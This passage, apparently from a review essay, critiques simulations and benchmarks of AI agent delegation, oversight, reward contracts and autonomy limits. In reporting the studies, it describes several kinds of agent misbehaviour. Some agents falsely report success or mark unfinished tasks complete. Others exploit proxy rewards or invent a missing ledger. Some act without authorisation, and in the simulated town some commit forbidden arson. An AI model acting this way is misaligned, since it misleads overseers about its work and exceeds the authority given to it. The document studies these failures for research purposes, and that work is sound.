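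A simplified version shows how the utility sets authority. Ignore operational risk and intervention costs, and suppose that following the AI completely would add g to the expected return and move the position by a distance d. The utility is then αg − λ₂αB − λ₃α²d², and the best weight is

$$\alpha^* = \frac{g-\lambda_2 B}{2\lambda_3 d^2},$$

within the limits of 0 and 1. The AI gets no authority until its expected advantage exceeds the penalty for uncertainty. For a given advantage, it gets less authority the further its advice is from the conventional process.

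Belief-at-Risk (B) is zero when the organisation is certain that a crash has begun, because H is then zero, even though the expected loss is at its highest. The score in Dixon's benchmark also penalises authority when an adverse state is likely, which may compensate for this.

Dixon averaged the governance utility over 100 runs for each of four kinds of AI.

| Quality of the AI | Best rule | Utility | Runner-up | Utility |
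|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistently poor | Bayesian shrinkage | −0.0016 | Adaptive policy | −0.0022 |
| Unstable | Adaptive policy | 0.0482 | SR 11-7 style | 0.0389 |
| Improving | Adaptive policy | 0.0557 | SR 11-7 style | 0.0077 |
| High | Adaptive policy | 0.0472 | SR 11-7 style | −0.0042 |

No rule performed best in every case. Shrinkage did best when the AI was persistently poor, but by only 0.0006, and Dixon gives no uncertainty intervals for these averages, so this might be a tie. Dixon concludes that simple rules are enough when the AI is reliably bad and that adaptive delegation is worth its added complexity when the AI's quality changes.

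The table only partly supports that conclusion. The adaptive policy gains a lot when the AI is improving, but its lead is smallest, at 0.009, when the AI is unstable. Its lead is largest, at 0.051, when the AI is consistently good, probably because the other rules were too cautious with a good AI. Dixon describes those rules without formulas, so it is hard to tell whether better tuning would have closed the gap. The adaptive policy also has a built-in advantage, because Dixon designed it to maximise the objective on which he scores all six policies.

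Investment results were less one-sided. On the Sharpe ratio, which measures return per unit of risk, the adaptive policy and the confidence threshold had the same average rank. In a separate set of 500 runs per scenario, full delegation to a near-perfect AI grew the portfolio by 8.9% a year, compared with 6.1% under the adaptive policy. When the AI broke down partway through, full delegation lost 2.5% a year and the adaptive policy gained 5.6%. The adaptive policy's annual growth was therefore 2.8 points lower than full delegation's in the first scenario and 8.1 points higher in the second. If those were the only two possibilities, the adaptive policy would have higher average growth once the chance of a breakdown passed about 26%. In the breakdown scenario, though, the conventional process without the AI grew the portfolio by 5.3% a year, almost as much as the adaptive policy.

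Dixon also replayed historical market data with stored AI outputs, which he degraded by varying amounts. The AI's average authority rose from 0.26 with the most degraded outputs to 0.76 with the originals, as intended, but the Sharpe ratio fell from 1.54 to −0.08. The policy allocated authority coherently, which is what Dixon said he was testing, but an organisation would also want outcomes to improve.

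In one experiment, Dixon varied the AI's stated confidence while holding everything else fixed, and the weight on its advice did not change at all. He had already proved that this follows from the equations, so the experiment could hardly have failed. It is a useful check that the code matches the proof, but it isn't additional evidence that ignoring stated confidence is wise.

### When one mistake makes the next more likely

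Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, model a risk that comes from the agent's own history. For example, a coding agent misreads a failing test and edits the wrong file, and the misleading result of that edit causes it to get the next diagnosis wrong. They represent this with a Hawkes process, in which every incident raises the rate of further incidents, an effect that fades over time.

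The stronger this triggering effect is, the more incidents human checking prevents. Suppose each incident triggers n more on average. One original mistake then leads to an average total of 1/(1 − n) incidents, counting itself, which is 1.33 when n is 0.25, 2 when n is 0.5 and 4 when n is 0.75. In the simulator, a human who checks with effort e multiplies n by 1 − e. Checking at half effort would reduce the total from 4 to 1.6 when n is 0.75, but only from 1.33 to 1.14 when n is 0.25.

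Either a human or an AI controls the simulated project. The human costs more but can check the work, and every handover carries a fee. A controller takes the project's quality and past incidents as input and sets how urgently control should change hands. Yan and colleagues trained the controller by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. They gave it memory filters, which are counters that go up by one at each incident and then decay at different speeds. They evaluated it on 4,096 new simulated paths from each starting regime. Less negative scores are better.

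| Policy | Score, starting under AI | Score, starting under a human |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate optimum with full information | −93.262 | −94.230 |
| Learned controller | −93.608 | −94.676 |
| Learned controller without memory filters | −94.954 | −97.219 |
| AI always in control | −98.127 | – |
| Human always in control | – | −96.027 |

The learned controller improved the score by 4.519 over fixed AI control and by 1.351 over fixed human control. The score has no natural unit, but these gains close about 93% of the gap between fixed AI control and the approximate optimum, and about 75% of the gap between fixed human control and that optimum. Both gains are much larger than the sampling error across simulated paths.

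The 90% intervals treat the trained controller as fixed, so they don't account for the possibility that training it again would produce a different one. Of eight learned variants, this was the only one to beat permanent human control when a human started in control. The same memory filters did not improve two other learning algorithms. A manager who commissioned a controller of this general type could easily end up with one that did worse than leaving a person in charge.

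Yan and colleagues then varied the assumptions. When the AI started in control, the human was in control for 46.4% of the time in the main setting, 0.9% when incidents were half as contagious and 73.6% when they were one and a half times as contagious. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 0.75 to 1.25 times its baseline cut the human's share from 76.0% to 13.7%. A higher handover fee mostly made the controller keep whoever started in control.

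The right amount of supervision depends heavily on how likely one mistake is to lead to others, and there is little evidence on that. Yan and colleagues fitted models to records of coding agents at work, with and without incident history. On 78 held-out sessions containing 52 incidents, including the history improved predictions of when incidents occurred, and the 90% interval for the improvement excluded zero. A second dataset of 9,017 agent decisions gave a similar result. Yan and colleagues describe both analyses as exploratory.

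Clustering doesn't prove that one mistake causes another, because harder coding sessions will contain more mistakes even if none causes the next. If difficulty explains the clustering, recent incidents would still be a good reason for a human to take over, but checking wouldn't prevent later incidents in the way the simulator assumes. Yan and colleagues also assume that the supervisor notices every incident immediately. Late detection would let incidents accumulate before the human took over, which might make it better to supervise throughout.

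### Paying for success that the agent only reports

Su simulates ways of rewarding a personal assistant agent. The agent receives 3,000 tasks of varying value and difficulty, some of which require permission to send messages, run code or spend money. Su compares four arrangements, running each one 20 times and discarding the first 300 tasks of every run. The first has no bonus and gives the agent a fixed model and fixed permissions. The second keeps that setup and adds a claim bonus, which gives the agent half a task's value whenever it reports success. The third uses a verified bonus, awarded only when the reported success passes checking. The fourth, the full mechanism, adds routing, which picks the model, thinking time and amount of checking for each task, and an authority ladder, on which the agent earns wider permissions through verified work.

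| Arrangement | Verified success | Gaming rate | Value to the principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0.544 | 0.333 | 5,269 |
| Claim bonus | 0.547 | 0.333 | −3,166 |
| Verified bonus | 0.632 | 0.148 | −766 |
| Full mechanism | 0.811 | 0.115 | 6,986 |

Value to the principal is the worth of the completed tasks minus resource costs and payments. The gaming rate is supposed to be the share of reported successes that are false, but in every row it equals reported success minus verified success, so it seems to be a share of all tasks. As shares of reported successes, the rates would be about 0.38, 0.38, 0.19 and 0.12, in the same order.

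The claim bonus lost money because the principal paid it without getting any additional work. The agent reported success on about 88% of tasks, and the average task was worth about 7.1. A bonus of half that value on 88% of tasks averages about 3.1 per task, or 8,400 over the 2,700 tasks that Su counted. The completed work was worth only about 6,200. The bonuses could exceed the value of the work because a fixed agent completed only 14% of the complex tasks, which are the most valuable, and reported success on many that it had failed.

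Su concludes that a bonus without verification "buys claims, not work". In this simulator it doesn't buy claims either. The probability that the agent tries to pass off a failure as a success is

$$g = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(1.5-2.5vq)}},$$

where v is the level of verification and q is how easy the task is to check. The bonus doesn't appear in the formula. Without verification, g is 82% whatever the agent earns, so equal gaming rates with no bonus and with a claim bonus were an assumption.

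The bonus could have increased effort, but in Su's equations maximum effort multiplies the odds of success by only 1.35. The principal pays out half the value of every success, so the bonus by itself breaks even only if it at least doubles the success rate. Extra effort can't do that, so a cash bonus of this size was bound to lose money even with perfect verification.

Other apparent findings are also built into the simulator. Su reports that effort halves after about 42 tasks with no bonus, 80 with a claim bonus and 299 with a verified bonus, and treats this order as consistent with the theory. But the simulator uses a different decay rate for each arrangement, and the assumed rates imply half-lives of 42, 83 and 277 tasks. It also adds a preference for effort only under the full mechanism, strong enough to produce an effort of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 without any pay.

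Most of the full mechanism's advantage comes from routing and authority. Replacing the authority ladder with fixed permissions cut the return on resources by 48%, but raising or lowering the bonus had no detectable effect. This suggests that the autonomy limit matters more than the reward contract. However, the simulator's assumptions favour that conclusion, because an agent without the required permission can't complete a task, while the widest permissions add an expected harm of only 0.032 per task. If the agent occasionally deleted a customer's records, the ladder could look much less attractive.

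The comparison also omits a mechanism that keeps the routing and the ladder but drops the bonus, which may be the best option for a principal that pays in cash. Su's figures imply that the full mechanism produced about 17,000 of value after resource costs and paid out about 10,000 of it, nearly all in bonuses. Dropping the bonus would probably have roughly doubled the principal's net value. Testing every set of limits with every contract would have included this combination.

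Su mainly envisions the bonus as computing credit that the agent can spend later. Credits cost the principal money only when the agent uses them. With costs counted this way, the claim bonus was harmless, with a return of 7.12 compared with 7.09 for no bonus. The losses apply when the bonus is paid in cash that leaves the organisation, for example as fees to the agent's supplier.

### Agents that learn to exploit a reward

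A modeller can train an agent on a reward and observe what it does, rather than specifying in advance how it responds to incentives. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) did this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They built four simulated environments, including traffic control and pandemic policy, and rewarded agents on proxies for the true objective. They varied the agents' capability by changing model size, training time and how finely the agents could perceive and act. More capable agents often scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true objective.

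In one traffic experiment, the agent drove a car joining a motorway and was rewarded for the average speed of all cars. Smaller models merged, but larger ones stopped the car on the slip road, which kept the motorway fast and left the car stuck. The behaviour changed suddenly as model size increased, so tests on the smaller models would have given little warning. In Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model, by contrast, effort shifts steadily as the reward rises.

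Later work has found the same problem in training much larger models. In *Can LLM Agents Automate Reinforcement Learning for Text-to-Speech?* (2026), an AI agent ran the training of a speech generator and designed part of the reward itself. The reward for Mandarin included a quality measure that overstated the improvement by up to 56% compared with a measure kept out of training. The two measures agreed for English, where the reward didn't include the first one. This suggests that the reward caused the overstatement, and it supports keeping at least one quality measure out of any contract. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), which Su cites, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a model that learned to exploit rewards in one setting became misaligned more broadly.

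Training an agent lets researchers observe its response instead of assuming it, but the observation applies only to that agent in that environment. If responses change abruptly with capability, an organisation that simulates a contract with this year's model may have to repeat the simulation when the supplier upgrades the model.

### Do the assumptions decide the ranking?

One objection to these simulations is that their results only reflect the assumptions built into them. This applies to much of Su's comparison of bonuses and to Dixon's test of stated confidence. The usual reply is that a simulation can show which assumptions the ranking of policies depends on, even if it can't show which are true. That reply works for the takeover model, because Yan and colleagues varied the strength of contagion and the cost of human control and reported how much the policy changed, so readers who disagree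 with the main setting can look up the result for another.

Sensitivity analysis works less well for Su, who changed five parameters by 50% in each direction and found that the full mechanism's return on resources always beat the no-bonus baseline. The parameters were the difference in ability between models, the cost of delay, the cost of effort, the weight on the future and the price of tokens. Su didn't vary the harm from wide permissions, the formula for false reports or the size of the bonus. A sensitivity analysis can look reassuring if it leaves out the assumptions most likely to change the ranking. Asking what would reverse the ranking is harder to get wrong. For the bonus, the ranking would reverse only if effort doubled the success rate.

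Simulation can also check a paper's algebra without making any claim about real agents. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) derives a formula for how long an agent can run before its errors drift past an acceptable level. Its simulations confirmed that doubling the drift halves this time, but showed that the formula overstates the time by about 20%. The corrected figure would apply to a real agent only if the paper's other assumptions held, including that the checker catches a fixed share of errors and that agents never adapt to the checker.

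Su ran a small test of the assumed responses, using two real language models on 60 office-style tasks. Telling the model that its bonus and continued employment depended on success changed the success rate from 90% to 87%, a difference easily due to chance. Across the runs with and without this message, a small model failed 14 times and falsely reported success once. The simulator's formula for unverified work, which has agents attempt a false report after 82% of failures, would have predicted about 11 false reports. That rate looks too high for short tasks like these, though an agent that controls its own reporting over several weeks might behave differently.

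The same experiment tested routing. Sending the more valuable tasks to a stronger model and allowing one retry after a failed check raised success to 100% but multiplied the cost by 4.8. Under a neutral prompt, the value per unit of cost fell from 6.64 to 1.62, whereas the full mechanism had more than doubled that ratio in the simulator. The results differ partly because the small model already succeeded on 90% of the real tasks, which left little room for improvement. The two tests also measure cost differently. Waiting time makes up nearly all of the simulated baseline's cost and tokens about 1%, while the experiment with real models counts only tokens, weighted by price.

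## Simulations in which a language model does the work

Su's formula greatly overestimated how often a real language model would falsely report success. Putting the model itself into the simulator avoids this kind of error, because the designers don't have to specify in advance how the agent responds to a limit or a target. They still have to supply everything around the agent, including the customers, the colleagues, the person who answers its requests for approval, and the rules for scoring its work, and these can affect the results as much as the agent does.

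### Five levels of autonomy in the beer game

The beer distribution game simulates a supply chain of four companies. A factory supplies a distributor, which supplies a wholesaler, which supplies a retailer, which serves the customers. Every week each company decides how much to order from its supplier. Deliveries are slow, so players tend to order too much when stock runs short and too little once the late deliveries arrive. Small changes in what customers buy can become large swings in orders at the factory, a pattern known as the bullwhip effect.

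In *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents run all four companies for ten simulated weeks. Each company began with 16 units of stock, and customers wanted between 2 and 12 units a week. An order took two weeks to reach the supplier, and the goods took another two weeks to arrive. Each unit in stock cost 1 euro, and each unit owed to a customer cost 2 euros. Every agent's targets were to keep its own costs low, avoid adding to the bullwhip effect, and maintain a service level of at least 95%.

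The autonomy limit was a passage in the agent's instructions, and Trumpler and colleagues used five versions of it. In the tightest version, the user drives every decision and the agent needs approval before it carries out anything it has suggested. In the middle version, the agent takes the lead but consults the user for expertise or preferences. In the loosest version, the user can only watch. The researchers changed the version for one company at a time and kept the other three companies on the middle version. They ran 12 games for each combination of company and version, 240 in total.

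They then scored how autonomous each agent had been in practice. Their framework distinguishes delegation, in which someone hands the agent a task, from consultation, in which the agent keeps the task but asks for information or approval. It also includes collaboration, in which both sides plan or carry out the task together, but collaboration doesn't enter the score. If the agent worked on N tasks, created N_I of them itself and consulted the user about N_C, its autonomy score is

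$$AS = w_1\frac{N_I}{N} + w_2\left(1-\frac{N_C}{N}\right),$$

where the two weights add up to 1. An agent that created eight of its ten tasks and asked about two of them would score 0.8 whatever the weights.

The first term makes a model that writes long to-do lists look more autonomous, even if it makes no more decisions without the user. An agent that starts with three assigned tasks and adds three of its own scores 0.5, while one that splits the same work into 27 smaller tasks scores 0.9.

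For each company, Trumpler and colleagues fitted a straight line relating cost to the autonomy score.

| Company | Mean cost (euros) | Fitted change in cost as the score rises from 0 to 1 (euros) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | 308 | −196 | 0.167 |
| Distributor | 211 | −211 | 0.028 |
| Wholesaler | 190 | +60 | 0.573 |
| Retailer | 157 | +68 | 0.018 |

The p-value is the probability of a slope at least this steep if autonomy and cost were unrelated. Higher autonomy went with lower costs upstream, at the factory and distributor, and with higher costs downstream. Only the slopes for the distributor and the retailer pass the usual 5% threshold, and neither would pass at 1.25%, the threshold after a standard correction for testing four companies. The evidence for the pattern is somewhat stronger in a combined regression, where the slope rises by about 110 euros with each step towards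 the customer (p = 0.015). The scores ran from 0.33 to 0.97 but averaged 0.83, so a few games with low scores strongly influence all these slopes.

Trumpler and colleagues suggest that upstream companies see distorted demand, which may make independent planning more useful, while a retailer sees its customers directly and may benefit from closer human oversight. The experiment can't support the claim about the retailer, because the simulated user was a one-line rule that approved every request. Consulting it lowered the agent's autonomy score but could never correct a bad order. If autonomy did raise the retailer's costs, it must have done so by changing how the model ordered.

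The slopes may not show an effect of autonomy. The researchers set the version of the instructions, but their regressions use the autonomy score, which partly depends on how the game went. A distributor whose stock is running out might ask for help more often. It would then have a low score and high costs even if asking did no harm, which would produce the downward slope in the table. Comparing average costs under each of the five versions would avoid this problem.

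The game was also very short relative to its delays. Customers wanted 32 units in the first four weeks, but the retailer started with 16, and nothing it ordered could arrive before week five. Unless goods were already on their way at the start, at least 16 of the 70 units that customers wanted had to arrive late, so the retailer could fill at most 77% of demand on time and could not meet the 95% target under any autonomy limit. Its fill rate averaged 29%. An order placed after week six would arrive too late to count, so these results mostly describe a company recovering from an initial shortage.

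### A vague brief and a detailed one

*Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows* (Milsom, 2025) also compares high autonomy with low autonomy but uses the terms differently. The agent has the same tools in both conditions, but the low-autonomy brief leaves it less to work out for itself. In one task, the agent checks each beneficiary's share of a trust in a customer database against the share in the trust deed. Both briefs include the document names. The low-autonomy brief adds numbered steps, a requirement for an extra column showing the difference, and instructions to read the local copies and upload the result.

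Milsom built 12 tasks inside TheAgentCompany, a simulated office with shared files, a chat system and a project tracker. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Programs checked most of the work at 49 checkpoints, for example by recalculating a total from the source files.

| Brief | Checkpoints passed | Tasks completed | Mean steps | Mean cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High autonomy | 24 of 49 | 2 of 12 | 10.8 | $0.137 |
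| Low autonomy | 34 of 49 | 4 of 12 | 12.3 | $0.124 |

The model's cost per completed task fell from about 82 cents to 37 cents. These figures leave out the time spent writing the detailed brief, which could easily cost more than the model on a one-off task. The savings would cover that cost much sooner on a task repeated for every client, such as a year-end tax summary.

Nearly all the improvement came from analytical tasks, where the average pass rate rose from 57% to 82%. On three tasks that required work across several systems, such as arranging a meeting with a colleague, the rate stayed at about 36%. The agent had trouble logging in, uploading files and sending messages, and a clearer brief didn't fix those problems.

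Part of the gain may have come from better directions to the files. Milsom put local copies in the agent's workspace under both conditions, but only the detailed brief told the agent to use them. Under the vague brief, an agent that couldn't open a file sometimes invented a ledger and carried on. For a wealth manager, an invented ledger would be worse than an unfinished task, and a score based on completed steps may not fully reflect the difference. Requiring the agent to stop when a source is missing would address this problem directly.

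The pass rate also depends on the scoring. With the same model, the agent passed only 8 of 54 checkpoints (15%) on twelve finance tasks from the original TheAgentCompany, compared with 49% on the new suite. Milsom attributes much of the difference to finer checkpoints and better grading, but the tasks also changed, so it is hard to say how much. The agent completed only two tasks in twelve on the new suite, so its 49% pass rate doesn't mean it could do half of an assistant's job.

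### Asking a model what it would do

Building a simulated office is a lot of work, so an organisation might instead describe situations to the model and ask whether it would act or check first. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests how far such answers can be trusted.

The benchmark contains 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model chooses whether to act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder, and the proposed action moves a thumbnail to the trash. In a matching scenario, the proposed action deletes the same thumbnail permanently. There are 48 such pairs. The two scenarios in a pair differ in whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake, whether anyone can undo the action, or who will see the result.

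Pochampally gave all the scenarios to ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. He then turned 48 of them into tasks. In these tasks, the model received the instruction and a set of simulated tools but no proposed action, and it could use the tools or ask the user a question. Every model asked the user less often in the tasks than it had chosen to ask permission in the questionnaire. The rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and from 40.0% to 6.7% for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

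Errors of this size would be serious for a business planning its staffing. If 1,000 requests like these arrived in a month, a manager relying on the questionnaire would expect 475 questions from Flash-Lite but receive about 42. The manager would therefore assign far too many people to answer questions and far too few to check what the agent had done without asking.

The cause of the gap is unclear because the two settings differ in several ways. In the tasks, the model has to think of an action itself, the prompt doesn't mention permission, and the answer takes a different form. One innocent explanation would be that models choosing their own action pick a milder one that needs no permission. That can't explain most of the cases in which a model used the tool from the original proposal, because two reviewers who examined a sample of 200 calls estimated that 94% and 96% of such calls did what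 the proposal intended. It could still explain some of the other cases. On the 29 scenarios where Pochampally could compare exact details, models used the proposed tool in 60% to 84% of runs.

The questionnaire was also a poor guide to which model was more cautious. Models that more often chose to act in the questionnaire were, if anything, less likely to use the proposed tool in the tasks, though this relationship nearly disappears without the two Gemini models. However, each model tended to use the tool more often in the scenarios where it more often chose to act in the questionnaire, with correlations between 0.41 and 0.75. An organisation could therefore use a questionnaire to find the cases most worth simulating, but it shouldn't use one to estimate how often the agent will escalate.

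The questionnaire had problems even as a measure of judgment. Pochampally asked the same questions in five equivalent formats, and the rate at which GPT-OSS-20B chose to act varied by 52.5 percentage points across them, compared with 4.2 points for Claude Opus 4.8. After seeing the scenarios, he also wrote a crude keyword rule to show what an agreement score can fail to measure. The rule agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models. But its answer changed in only 9 of the 48 matched pairs, so it was mostly insensitive to the differences the pairs were designed to test. The models responded as intended in 46% to 71% of the pairs.

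The annotators were computer-science students who agreed only moderately, so their answers are not a reliable standard for how often an agent should ask. A company would have to label its own cases, but it could easily copy the matched pairs. For example, a refund desk could give the agent the same claim for 50 euros and for 5,000 euros and see whether its behavior changes.

The results were much better when Pochampally stated the rules. Three models followed explicit written policies with 97% to 100% accuracy, averaged over cases that called for acting and cases that called for asking. All three also made every decision correctly at 17 decision points from a simulated shop, where they could use tools. This is encouraging for limits such as "ask before any permanent deletion". The middle version of the beer-game instructions, by contrast, tells the agent to consider carefully when to consult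 the user, which leaves the model with the difficult task of deciding when to do so.

A simulation of escalation also needs a user who can answer the model's questions. When a task ended with a question, Pochampally replied with a fixed approval and let the model continue. After simple requests for permission, the model used the tool 97.5% of the time. After questions about timing, it did so only a third of the time, since "yes" doesn't tell an agent whether to send an email today or tomorrow. A rule that approves everything, like the one in the beer game, would handle many of these questions badly. Real managers also misjudge what they approve, which should be studied in experiments with people.

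### Changing the target

*MiniCorp* (Zeng, Dai et al., 2026) reports a pair of runs that comes close to testing a stated target. MiniCorp simulates an online seller of chargers and other electronics. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol hold permanent jobs in areas such as supply, quality, advertising and finance. Each can propose certain actions from a fixed list, and a chief executive agent accepts or rejects them. Accepted actions take effect the following week in a simulated market with its own customers, rival sellers, search engine and advertising auctions.

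Both runs began from the same state, used the same market rules and gave the chief executive the same power of approval. In one, Zeng and colleagues told the chief executive and the heads of advertising and finance to tolerate short-term losses on advertising in order to learn about the market and build future sales. In the other, they gave no such guidance.

| Result after 26 weeks | With guidance | Without guidance |
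|---|---|---|
| Advertising | about $1,700 | about $50 |
| Revenue | about $31,000 | under $200 |
| Gross profit before advertising | $3,645 | $43 |
| Gross profit after advertising | $1,913 | −$7 |

The unguided firm barely traded. The search engine in this market ranks products partly by their past clicks and sales, so a new product gets few visitors until someone pays to advertise it. The guidance told the agents to do what this market rewards, and following it would probably have been expensive in a market where advertising had no effect on later rankings. The runs show that a short instruction can greatly change a firm's behaviour, but they are less informative about whether the instruction was a good one to follow.

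The guided firm's extra profit isn't a clean measure of what advertising earned. There is only one run of each kind, the profit figures leave out refunds, written-off stock and overheads, and the guided firm also made other improvements. Its listing agent rewrote a charger's title to match what shoppers were searching for, and weekly sales rose from 91 to 189 units at a price of $24.95. That is about $4,700 a week, which would exceed the firm's total revenue after about six weeks, so sales can't have stayed at that level for longer if the figures come from the same run. The new title may be partly a result of the guidance, though, since advertising generates the search reports that the agent used.

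In a separate test of the market, Zeng and colleagues found that each additional dollar of advertising returned only 53 cents of contribution within the period they observed. An instruction to tolerate losses could therefore become costly if the agents kept increasing the budget, so a principal would want to test the instruction together with a spending cap.

Targets can also change what agents report. One MiniCorp agent asked another to pause 19 listings for products that were out of stock. The second agent sent back detailed, data-filled replies, paused nothing and marked the task complete. Zeng and colleagues present this as evasive behaviour that nobody had specified. It might equally be a failure to keep track of the request, and one case isn't enough to tell which. The distinction hardly matters when choosing a reward contract, because one that counted completed tasks would have rewarded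 the agent either way. A simulator, however, can check whether the listings are still live.

Pressure may also lead agents to exceed their limits. Pochampally summarises AuthorizationBench, an anonymous paper under review that built 286 tasks from 44 real cases of agents exceeding their authority. According to this summary, agents across several models and set-ups acted without authorisation in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, and did so more often under ordinary pressure than under prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads. A demanding sales target could well create such pressure, but these overall rates don't isolate the effect of targets. Testing that would mean running the same tasks with and without the target, and counting unauthorised actions separately from the score that the target rewards.

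### Whether the simulated market behaves like a market

The benefit of the MiniCorp guidance depended on how its market responds to advertising, so it is crucial that the market be realistic. Zeng and colleagues warn of "simulator overfitting", in which agents learn regularities that hold only in the simulator. To guard against this, they intervene in the market and compare its response with patterns that other researchers or Amazon have reported. For each test, they start two copies of the world from the same saved state, change one thing in one copy and, where possible, use the same random draws in both.

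The simplest test changed a price by 10%. The responses imply that a cut raised unit sales by about 36% and a rise lowered them by about 26%, which Zeng and colleagues consider close to published estimates. A second test cut the price by 20% for four weeks and then restored it. Sales were 71% above those in the unchanged world during the discount, 31% above for the next four weeks and 11% above for the six weeks after that. In a third test, a product was out of stock for two weeks. It lost more sales after it was restocked than while it was unavailable, and its sales in week 26 were still 36% lower than in the unchanged world. The fourth test increased advertising, which raised paid sales at once and unpaid sales gradually. Rival sellers' losses equaled 84% of the advertiser's gain.

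These tests are more demanding than checking that a snapshot of the market looks plausible, but they are less independent than they appear. The discount, the stockout and the advertising all have lasting effects because recent sales improve a product's position in the search results. Zeng and colleagues wrote that rule into the simulator, so lasting effects in the right direction were likely. They didn't tune the size or duration of the effects, but apart from the price test, they compared mainly the direction and order of events with outside evidence. For advertising, that evidence is Amazon's own account of how its search rankings work.

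The size of an effect can decide which delegation policy looks best. Suppose a company is choosing how much its agent may spend on stock without approval, and a low limit causes an occasional two-week stockout while the agent waits for an answer. The low limit looks like a bad policy if sales in the simulation are still down by a third months later, but it may be a sensible precaution if sales of real chargers recover within a month. Before relying on the result, the company would need to check how quickly sales of its own products recovered after past stockouts. Zeng and colleagues also have not yet repeated their tests across independently generated markets, so another set of customers and rivals could respond differently.

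Realism inside the firm is harder to establish. Of 30,248 pieces of work in the agents' queues, 58% were left over from the previous week, 31% came from colleagues and 11% came from the agent's own plan. This resembles office life, as Zeng and colleagues say, but they don't compare it with records from a real office. They also tested whether the firm could handle ten kinds of trouble, such as a supplier sending defective goods. In 11 of 20 runs the firm proposed the right action and the chief executive accepted it, and in four more it did part of what was needed. A company with many experienced staff might do considerably better. If so, MiniCorp overstates the harm from a badly placed limit.

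### When only the model changes

Other simulations of whole organisations keep the rules the same and compare models. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), a model runs a simulated company for 500 days, starting with a million dollars in cash. Like Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a vending-machine business, it tests whether an agent can manage a business over a long period. *CEO-Bench* runs each of 16 models three times from the same random seed, which is weak evidence of how a model would manage in a different market. A separate paper, *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026), also calls its benchmark CEO-Bench, but tests strategic decisions about allocating resources. It lists a comparison with human executives or business students as future work.

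A buyer can use results like these to decide which model to license, but not to decide whether that model should be allowed to spend 1,000 dollars or 100,000 without approval. A model that ends with the most money might have earned it by taking risks that a particular company would never allow, and a weaker model with a tight budget might suit that company better.

A simulation of a small town provides the best evidence that the surrounding agents matter. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five copies of the town for 15 days, each with ten agents. The agents had to obtain enough energy to survive, could pass laws by voting, and had more than 120 tools. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. Everything else was the same, including rules against theft, violence and arson.

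| Town | Agents alive after 15 days | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Rose throughout |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead within four days) | Rose rapidly until the population died out |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few |
| Mixed | 3 | Rose quickly, then levelled off |

Akkil and colleagues work for Emergence AI, which developed the platform. They ran each town several times and say that the general outcome was consistent, but their detailed figures describe one run of each. They also report that agents running on a given model behaved differently in the mixed town than in the town where every agent used that model. The mixed town had ten agents and four models, an average of 2.5 agents per model, so the size of any such difference is uncertain.

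Even a modest effect would matter to a company whose agent deals with other firms' agents. A purchasing agent might stay within its limits in every simulation where the suppliers are copies of the same model, but behave differently when it negotiates with a more aggressive supplier. The company can at least vary the simulated counterparties and include some that lie or apply pressure.

The town also illustrates a difference between two kinds of autonomy limit. The agents could read that arson was forbidden, but they had a tool for it, and some used it. In contrast, the software blocked any attempt to vote from outside the town hall, whatever the agent argued. The first kind of limit depends on the model's behaviour, so an organisation has to test it again whenever the supplier changes the model. For the second kind, the organisation mainly has to test how much useful work the block prevents.

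### From comparing models to comparing policies

Among these studies, only the beer game varied what the agent was supposed to do without approval, and only the paired MiniCorp runs varied a target. Milsom varied how detailed the brief was, which affects how much the agent decides for itself but does not change its permissions. DelegationBench, CEO-Bench and Emergence World mainly compare models.

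MiniCorp could support a test that combines different autonomy limits with different targets, and quality holds would be a natural place to start giving agents more autonomy. The firm's quality engineer can detect a defective batch but has no authority to put it on hold. The head of supply has that authority, and the two agents exchanged work 1,299 times, more than any other pair that didn't include the chief executive. The chief executive rejected only 13% of the proposals about quality incidents, compared with 29% of those about restocking and logistics. Zeng and colleagues also point out that placing a hold spends no money.

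The test would start from a saved state in which a supplier has begun to send defective goods. In one version, the engineer needs the agreement of the head of supply and the chief executive to hold a batch, as it does now. In another it can hold any batch alone, and in a third it can do so only up to a certain value. Each version would run with two targets for the engineer, such as the number of defects found and the total cost of defects and wrongly held stock, which gives six policies. Counting only the defects found gives the engineer a reason to hold good batches as well as bad ones. This might be expensive if the engineer has full authority, but needing a colleague's agreement might limit it.

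The simulator hides the true defect rates from the agents but makes them available for scoring, so the researchers could count both kinds of mistake. They would need to run each policy many times, because the agents' choices would vary even with the same random draws in the market. They would also need to repeat the test with a slower or more careless chief executive.

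## Experiments with people who delegate and supervise

Most simulations of AI agents replace the human approver with a fixed rule. The beer game's simulated user approved every request, for example, and Yan and colleagues' simulated supervisor noticed every incident immediately. The quality of oversight that such a rule assumes can determine which autonomy limit looks best. Suppose a clerk at the refund desk checks the agent's decisions at a cost of 6 euros each, and the agent wrongly pays 10% of claims. Checking is worth the cost for claims above 60 euros if the clerk catches every error, but only for claims above 150 euros if she catches 40% of them.

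Experiments with people can replace these assumptions with measured rates. They can also test whether the principal always picks the best limit, as economic theory usually assumes.

### What people ask an agent to do

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) gave people a chance to profit by having a machine report false results. In the first experiment, 597 US adults saw ten die rolls on a screen and reported them, either themselves or through a simple program. They earned one cent per point reported, so honest reports earned 35 cents in total and ten sixes earned 60. Those who used the program instructed it in one of three ways.

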